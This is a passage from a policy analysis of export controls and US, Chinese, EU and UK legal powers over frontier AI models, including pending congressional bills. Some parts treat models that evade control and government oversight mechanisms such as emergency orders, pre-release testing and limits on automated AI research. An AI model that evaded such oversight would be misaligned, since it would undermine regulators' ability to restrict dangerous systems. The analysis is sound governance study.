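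The most important question about the ban is whether it covers a general model that happens to write exploits well. If it does, a Chinese developer could not export such a model even with a licence, and the easier terms for open-source releases might not help, since officials can hardly automatically permit something they have banned. If the ban covers only technology built for making malicious code, it has the same gap as the American entry 4D004. The narrow reading seems more likely because the ministries worked hard to keep open-source releases possible.

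### Security or industrial policy?

The ministry calls the revision routine and says it is "not aimed at any particular country, region or entity". AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents the revision as China's latest move to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to its competition with Washington. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that Chinese analysts want to stop core technologies from leaving the country.

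The list reflects both motives, preventing harm and protecting industry. The entries on malicious code address danger. The entries on solar panels, and on chip designs for manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres or below, seem intended much more to protect industries in which China leads or hopes to catch up. A test based on a model's world ranking probably also serves to protect industry, because it would restrict the best models rather than the most dangerous ones.

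Yuyuan Tantian criticises the United States for sorting countries into camps. China's thresholds apply to every destination, but the ministry promises easier terms for some exports among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China proposed.

### One model and five kinds of export

Suppose a Chinese company has trained the 2.8-trillion-weight model in the calculation above, without using any core or important data, and has not yet published it. The company's obligations depend on how it offers the model abroad.

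| What the company does | Now | If the draft becomes final |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses the weights to a data centre in Malaysia | Registers | Needs a licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers in Malaysia | Unclear | Can get an automatic licence |
| Serves Malaysian customers by API from China | Apparently nothing | Nothing |
| Posts the weights for anyone to download | Registers, as MiniMax did | Can get an automatic licence |
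| Shares the weights again after posting them | Nothing | Nothing |

The ministry generally treats the transfer of restricted technology from China to another country as an export. Xie and Huang (2026), in *Commerce Ministry Explains Revision of the Export Catalogue*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, quote the ministry's spokesperson as saying that installing a restricted model abroad is therefore covered. Access through an API, app or website is not covered, nor is a lightweight version on a customer's own device.

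The API exemption is of limited use to a company that wants fast service overseas. To answer Malaysian customers from a server in Singapore, the company must first send the weights to Singapore, and that export is controlled. An automatic licence would help if the server is in the company's own cloud. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS drew a similar distinction between a company's own data centres abroad and foreign customers.

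The ministry says the exemption also applies to "restricted" models. It has not extended the exemption to models trained on core data, and the ban on those models specifically mentions models offered as a service. A company would therefore be unwise to rely on the exemption to sell access to such a model abroad.

The draft controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. They do cover the first release of a new model, but the ministry says such releases qualify for automatic licensing, which will basically let companies export as soon as they file. The draft would therefore not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3, but officials would have learned of the release beforehand. That is more notice than BIS gets when an American developer posts weights, and it would give the Chinese government a chance to intervene if it changed its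 mind about open models. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which Rong also puts above 2 trillion parameters, is closed, so the exemption for public technology does not apply to it.

### Public and secret thresholds

China has published its thresholds, while the US government has classified the cyber benchmark for its federal review and kept the threshold secret. A Chinese developer can check whether its model is covered before negotiating a foreign sale by counting the model's weights and estimating its training compute. It could also use the comment period to argue that a threshold was too low. An American developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered, and if it thinks the NSA scored the model wrongly, it cannot prove the mistake.

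Companies can design around public thresholds, for example by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters or 59 agents. A secret test is harder to evade. The American benchmark also measures hacking ability directly, which is closer to the danger than anything China's tests for models measure.

Part of the difference comes from what each government measures. Publishing a parameter limit reveals nothing dangerous, but if the government released the questions in a hacking test, developers could train their models on them. That is a good reason to keep the questions secret, but a much weaker reason to hide the pass mark. UK AISI describes its simulated networks and reports how often each model takes them over, without releasing the networks themselves. The US government could do something similar, for instance by announcing that a model is covered if it takes over a hardened network in half its attempts.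 Companies would then know roughly whether their models were covered, and security experts could judge whether the threshold was set correctly.

### The EU's dual-use rules

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". They focus mainly on what happens when a dependent state loses access. But Europe also has developers, such as Mistral in France, and an EU export law could apply to them.

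Regulation 2021/821 controls exports of items with both civilian and military uses. It applies throughout the EU, though national authorities decide on licences. Its main list, Annex I, combines the lists agreed in international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group. The European Commission's September 2025 update added items such as quantum computers and some advanced computing chips, including items on which Wassenaar members had failed to reach consensus. It did not add an entry for model weights.

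The nearest entries cover intrusion software and have the same numbers as the American ones, including 4D004. They too cover a product only if someone "specially designed" or modified it for that purpose. The EU regulation doesn't define "specially designed", so a national authority has more freedom to interpret it than BIS does. Even so, applying the phrase to a general chatbot would be hard to justify.

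An export includes sending software or technology out of the EU electronically, or making it available electronically to people outside. If Mistral emailed private weights to a buyer in India, that would clearly be an export, but the weights would be an unlisted item. It is less certain whether API access counts, because the customer uses the software without receiving it, and the regulation doesn't address remote use directly. The EU has no general equivalent of the deemed export rule, so an Indian engineer in Paris could work with the weights of a listed model without a licence, although narrower rules cover technical assistance for weapons.

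Governments can also restrict unlisted items through catch-all clauses. Under Article 4, an exporter needs permission if the authority tells it that an item may be for use in weapons of mass destruction, or for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that already knows of such a use must report it. The authority's notice is fairly close to an American is-informed letter, but the grounds for it are narrower. "Military end use" mainly means building an item into military equipment, or using it to develop, make or maintain such equipment. A model for guiding a drone could qualify, but one that helps an intelligence officer write reports probably would not.

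The military clause may not apply to China. The regulation counts only embargoes that the Council of the EU, the OSCE or the UN Security Council has imposed by certain formal acts, and the EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration by national leaders in 1989. Lutnick's stated reason for restricting the Claude models, diversion to foreign military intelligence, would therefore be hard to use in Europe.

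Article 5 has another catch-all, for unlisted surveillance tools that may be used for repression. It applies only to products specially designed for covert surveillance, so it might cover a model that a company had adapted to analyse intercepted messages, but not the general-purpose model it was built from.

A member state that wanted to control weights quickly could put them on a national list. Article 9 allows this for reasons of public security or human rights, and France, Spain and the Netherlands have already used national measures for technologies such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. A French entry would bind exporters in France. Under Article 10, Germany could then apply the same requirement to a German exporter, but only by informing the company that the export raised a public security or human rights concern. A developer with offices in several countries might export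 from another one.

The EU list doesn't apply to software or technology "in the public domain", meaning made available without restrictions on its further dissemination. Copyright restrictions alone do not take an item out of the public domain, so the exemption should help developers who publish weights under a licence with conditions. Their position is more doubtful under the American rule. But the EU exemption is in the notes to the list, so on its face it doesn't limit the catch-all clauses. A government could still object if a company knowingly helped a foreign weapons programme to set up a public model.

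### Britain's lists

Britain's list of dual-use items is still very similar to the EU's, because Great Britain kept an earlier version of the EU regulation when it left the EU. Northern Ireland follows the current regulation. The British list has the same intrusion-software entries and a similar public-domain exemption. Britain also has national controls, which it extended in April 2024 to certain quantum, semiconductor and other emerging technologies, but not to model weights.

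Britain can restrict unlisted exports to China more easily than EU countries can. Since 2022, its military end-use control has covered China, and the government can require a licence by telling an exporter that an item may be for a military, police or security force there. The control can apply even if the item won't become part of a weapon. If a British company planned to send private model weights to a contractor for the Chinese army, officials could use this power to stop it, even though no entry on the control list mentions AI. They would first have to know about the plan, which the company isn't obliged to disclose.

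British law also restricts some technology transfers inside the country, when the person sharing the technology knows that someone will use it abroad for weapons of mass destruction. This restriction is much narrower than the American deemed export rule. A British order could not easily separate a company's foreign engineers from their own model, as Lutnick did in June.

### The AI Act's threshold is not an export control

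The EU's best-known threshold for AI, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, comes from the AI Act, not from export controls. The Act applies to general-purpose models that a provider places on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the provider must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the provider publishes the weights.

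The hypothetical Chinese model used 1.44 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is over this threshold. If its developer sells API access to customers in France, China's draft export list does not cover the sale, but the AI Act applies to it. If a French company trained an identical model and sold the private weights only to a buyer in India, the AI Act's rules for models on the EU market would not apply. The company would not need an export licence either, unless an authority invoked a catch-all clause or a national list.

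## Other United States powers and the bills before Congress

The US government has several powers besides the EAR that it could use against a dangerous model, but it has never used any of them to stop a release. To compare them, suppose an American company has trained a closed model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The model can take over a hardened network, and it could replace some of the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. The company plans to start selling API access worldwide next month.

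### The arms regulations

ITAR, the State Department's rules for weapons, cover items on the US Munitions List and "technical data," which is information required to design, make, operate or repair those items. Technical data does not include general principles that universities teach or information in the public domain.

The United States Munitions List doesn't include the hypothetical model. The closest entries cover biological agents modified to cause more casualties and electronic systems specially designed for intelligence work, neither of which describes a chatbot. But the list ends with a category for items that fit nowhere else, and the State Department could put the model there if it found that the model gave a critical military or intelligence advantage. The Arms Export Control Act largely bars courts from reviewing such listings.

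A listing would apply to almost everyone the June order applied to. The company would need permission for nearly every foreign customer and employee, and the department refuses almost all licences for China. The ITAR also cover "defense services", which include helping a foreigner to use or improve a listed weapon. They therefore suit API access better than the EAR, which mostly don't regulate services. If a model helped a customer in Brazil to improve a missile's guidance, its provider might already be breaking the ITAR, even though the model isn't on the list.

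Listing frontier models as munitions under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) would put a product people use for homework under the same controls as missiles. The State Department once controlled encryption as a munition and had to give that up. ITAR would make more sense for a model that a company had trained specifically to plan missile strikes.

### Emergency economic powers

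The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the legal basis for most American sanctions. The president can use it after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least largely from abroad, and courts rarely question such declarations. The president can then block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, such as a foreign customer's subscription to a frontier AI model.

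The main obstacle to an order under IEEPA is the statute's exemption for "information or informational materials", which Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994 to cover any format or medium. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, because people used the app to share videos and other protected material. Legion LegalTech invoked it against the June letter to Anthropic, but the argument would be much stronger against an order issued under IEEPA. Most of what a general model produces, such as a translated contract or a short story, is informational material in the ordinary sense of the term.

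The government could reasonably reply that the Treasury, which runs most sanctions, has long read the exemption as covering only material that already exists at the time of the transaction, and a model writes its answer after the customer asks. The exemption also leaves out some exports that the government controls for national security or to stop the spread of weapons. An order limited to answers about exploits and pathogens might therefore survive a legal challenge, while one that cut off the whole service would be vulnerable.

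### Rules on foreign information technology

The Commerce Department has separate rules for foreign information and communications technology, based on an order that Trump issued under IEEPA in 2019. They apply when the company that designed, made or supplied a product is owned by, controlled by or under the jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia. Commerce can then stop Americans from buying or using the product, as it did in 2024 with antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky.

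These rules cover foreign products coming into the United States, but the concern about the hypothetical model is that foreigners will use an American one. They might apply if the company had built its model on Alibaba's Qwen. They are better suited to Kimi K3, which Commerce could try to stop American cloud companies from hosting. A ban would not remove copies people had already downloaded, and anyone challenging it could cite the exemption for informational materials.

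### The Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can make companies fill government orders first, control how scarce goods are distributed, and demand information about an industry. President Biden used this last power in Executive Order 14110, since revoked, to make developers report on their training, their protection of model weights, and their safety test results. A president could make the same demand of a company planning to release a frontier model. Officials would learn how dangerous the model was, but the company could still release it.

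To stop the release, the president would have to use the power over distribution. There is a partial precedent from April 2020, when the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to require its approval for exports of some masks and gloves. But masks were scarce, and each one exported left one fewer for American hospitals, whereas foreigners can use a model without leaving less of it for Americans. The government could argue that the computing power is scarce and that the military needs it, but that would be an odd argument if its reason for stopping the release was that the model is too dangerous.

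The Defense Production Act is meant for obtaining supplies. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it that way against Anthropic, to make the company provide Claude on the military's terms. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them every few years.

### Nuclear secrecy

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information on designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel is secret from the moment someone works it out, even if that person has never seen a government document, and stays secret until the government declassifies it.

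The government relied on this rule in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The journalist Howard Morland, who had no security clearance, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren still stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing Morland's article, because he thought that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. The government later dropped the case, so no appeals court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own conclusions secret.

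A model that pieced together a weapon design from textbooks would be doing what Morland did, but for anyone who asked. The government could seek an injunction against its developer. The developer could also face criminal charges if it had reason to believe the answers would harm the United States or help a foreign country.

However, the act doesn't cover exploits or pathogens, where the hypothetical model is strong. Officials might cite the model's answer to a nuclear question as grounds for suspending the whole service, but filtering such questions would be enough. Congress could hardly write a similar law for biology, because so much of the dangerous knowledge is in published medical research.

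### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In February 2026, the Department of War used a procurement rule to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. HSF Kramer explains that the designation was a response to Anthropic's attempts to limit how the government used its technology. The company objected to terms allowing use for "all lawful purposes", which it thought could include fully automated killing and mass domestic surveillance.

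The laws on supply-chain risk let officials exclude a supplier from certain government purchases and keep its products out of contractors' work on those purchases. Congress wrote them mainly to stop adversaries from sabotaging government systems. They give the Pentagon no power over sales to anyone else. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public four months after the designation, and the government needed a different department and a different law to stop it. The Pentagon could refuse to buy the hypothetical model, which might put heavy pressure on a company with many defence customers, but the company could still release it.

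Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the designation made under one law, and in April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation made under another. HSF Kramer expected decisions in the late summer or autumn. The administration was still defending the designation in court later in the summer, according to the Center for American Progress.

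### Four bills

None of these laws sets a standard for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release, but three bills before Congress would create a body to do so. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in the newsletter Transformer on December 4. Each bill would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would amend ECRA.

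| Bill | What it covers | Who decides | Power to block | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations (July text) | Commerce Secretary; private verifiers assess developers | Emergency orders | July text in House committees; since revised |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Commerce regulator; private verifiers test | No release without approval | Senator Schiff announced its introduction on December 3 |
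| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Commerce Secretary; government staff test | Can refuse release; emergency orders | Discussion draft |
| Remote Access Security Act | Remote use of controlled items | BIS | Licence requirement | Passed the House in January; still in Congress in late July |

All four bills will lapse if they do not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

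#### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It went to two House committees as H.R. 9925 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July text would have overridden new state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports.

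That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets out in detail how the government could block a model. The first test is whether the model was trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later training. The hypothetical model would meet this test, but an equally dangerous one that used 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> would not. The regulator could raise the threshold but not lower it, which seems backwards because, as algorithms improve, models need less compute to reach the same capability.

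The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a covered model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The risk is "imminent" if it is present or impending, even if the disaster itself is not close. The hypothetical model could well qualify if its safeguards were weak.

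The definition excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). A developer could therefore cite a textbook that contains the same answer, but citing a rival's chatbot would help it less. This limit would have weakened Anthropic's main argument in June.

An order could apply to particular groups of people or means of access, so the Secretary could repeat the June ban on foreigners. An order could also cover a company's internal use of a model, which the export rules and the voluntary federal review mostly do not cover. It would extend to later models trained substantially on the restricted model's answers, unless the Secretary decided otherwise.

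The procedure has several steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The Secretary can issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and renew it on new findings.
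4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

The June controls on Claude lasted 18 days. Under this bill, they could have begun and ended as a provisional order without any judge reviewing them, because courts could hear only constitutional challenges to the law itself before a final order. But the bill would have given Anthropic rights it did not have in June. Lutnick would have had to describe the danger and state what would end the order, and the company could have applied for the order's removal and received an answer within 14 days. Lutnick would also have had to send Congress a copy of the order within three days.

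A less obvious flaw in the bill is that it gives a Secretary who wants more discretion a good reason to keep the department's assessment methods secret. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the department has published, but if it has published none, no assessment is required.

The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not use ITAR, IEEPA or the Defense Production Act for that purpose. But they could give another reason, such as the concern about foreign military intelligence that Lutnick cited in June. The developer would then have to convince a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

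#### The MONITOR Act

Democratic Senator Adam Schiff announced this bill on December 3 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The FRONTIER Act would let a company launch a model unless the government stopped it, while the MONITOR Act would require the company to wait for approval. Hashim and colleagues describe this approval requirement as formalising the Trump administration's current approach.

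A slow regulator would keep the hypothetical model off the market even if nobody had found anything wrong with it. Deadlines and appeals therefore matter more in this bill than in the others. They would also matter in court, because a developer would probably call the approval requirement a prior restraint on speech. Hashim and colleagues don't mention a compute threshold or an appeal route in their comparison.

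#### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of this bill on November 19, and a discussion draft followed. Maloy is a Republican, so this is the only one of the three frontier bills with formal support from both parties.

Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before customers or the companies' own staff used them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against others. That liability would have given Hugging Face a much clearer claim against OpenAI in July.

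CAISI could also limit how quickly a company's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research. A limit on the rate of progress would be hard to enforce because there is no agreed, reliable measure yet of how good agents are at research.

The sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The announcement does not specify a compute threshold or a way to appeal. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If leading labs kept to the 2026 median of 49 days between frontier releases, each would release about eleven more models in that time.

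#### The Remote Access Security Act

This bill would let BIS require a licence when a foreigner uses a controlled item over the internet, which would settle much of the argument about whether API access is an export. It has no capability threshold and no test of a model, and it would not automatically cover the hypothetical model. BIS no longer has a list entry for frontier weights, so it would first have to write one or find another way to make the model a controlled item.

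The bill would also extend ECRA's limits on judicial review, so a company that lost foreign customers would have little more chance in court than Anthropic had in June. If Congress passed the bill by itself, an order like Lutnick's would be much easier to defend but no fairer.

### Other proposals

In July, after the Hugging Face intrusion, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, but their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

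Anthropic wrote its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A company that has been through an order like the one in June has obvious reasons to want limits on the government's power, but a bill that restricted existing powers without an adequate replacement would leave officials less able to respond to a real emergency.

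State law has been one of the main points of dispute. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act, the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. A supporter of the July FRONTIER Act replied in Policy Gradients that the new bill generally left states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. All three current bills go further and leave stronger state laws in place.

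### Is a statute worth having?

The best argument for a statute is that the government is already restricting models without one. If officials can choose among export law, emergency powers and informal pressure, a developer can't know which rules it has to satisfy. The Center for American Progress wants safeguards such as court review to apply whichever authority officials use, and warns that an administration could secretly demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of release. A statute with published criteria would make such a demand easier to challenge, although a developer would still have to be willing to complain.

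In a September letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked for binding standards written by the government and for mandatory independent audits. The FRONTIER Act would not meet the first demand, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

The most serious objection is that rules take too long. Under the July FRONTIER text, the regulator would have 180 days to write its first rules, and large developers would have at least a year to publish the safety frameworks it requires. A testing requirement also works only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an industry blueprint, points out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, makes a similar complaint about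 the July bill.

That is a reason to fund the regulator properly and start with emergency powers, which need fewer staff than approving every model. It may also be a reason to prefer government testers. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry starting from nothing. Private auditors may soon have more work anyway, because Trump's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

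Regulation can also favour large companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that some in industry objected to the audits and data-sharing in the Great American AI Act. The July FRONTIER text largely avoids placing such burdens on start-ups, because its independent assessments apply only to developers that, over three years, have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. An approval requirement like the MONITOR Act's is a bigger worry, because a start-up might have nothing to sell while it waited for approval, whereas an established company could keep selling its older models.

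Concern about losing ground to China is reasonable but easy to exaggerate. UK AISI estimates that closed models have a lead of four to seven months in hacking, so a one-month delay would use up between a seventh and a quarter of it. The American company could still train its next model during the delay, and anyone hoping to distil the new one would also have to wait. Long or unpredictable delays would do more damage, as foreign customers' reaction to the June order suggests.

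A statute is therefore worth having if it starts narrow. Emergency orders like those in the July FRONTIER text, with a capability test alongside the compute threshold, would be a better start than requiring approval for every release. Congress should also amend that text to require the Commerce Department to publish its methods and to let a judge review a provisional order within days.
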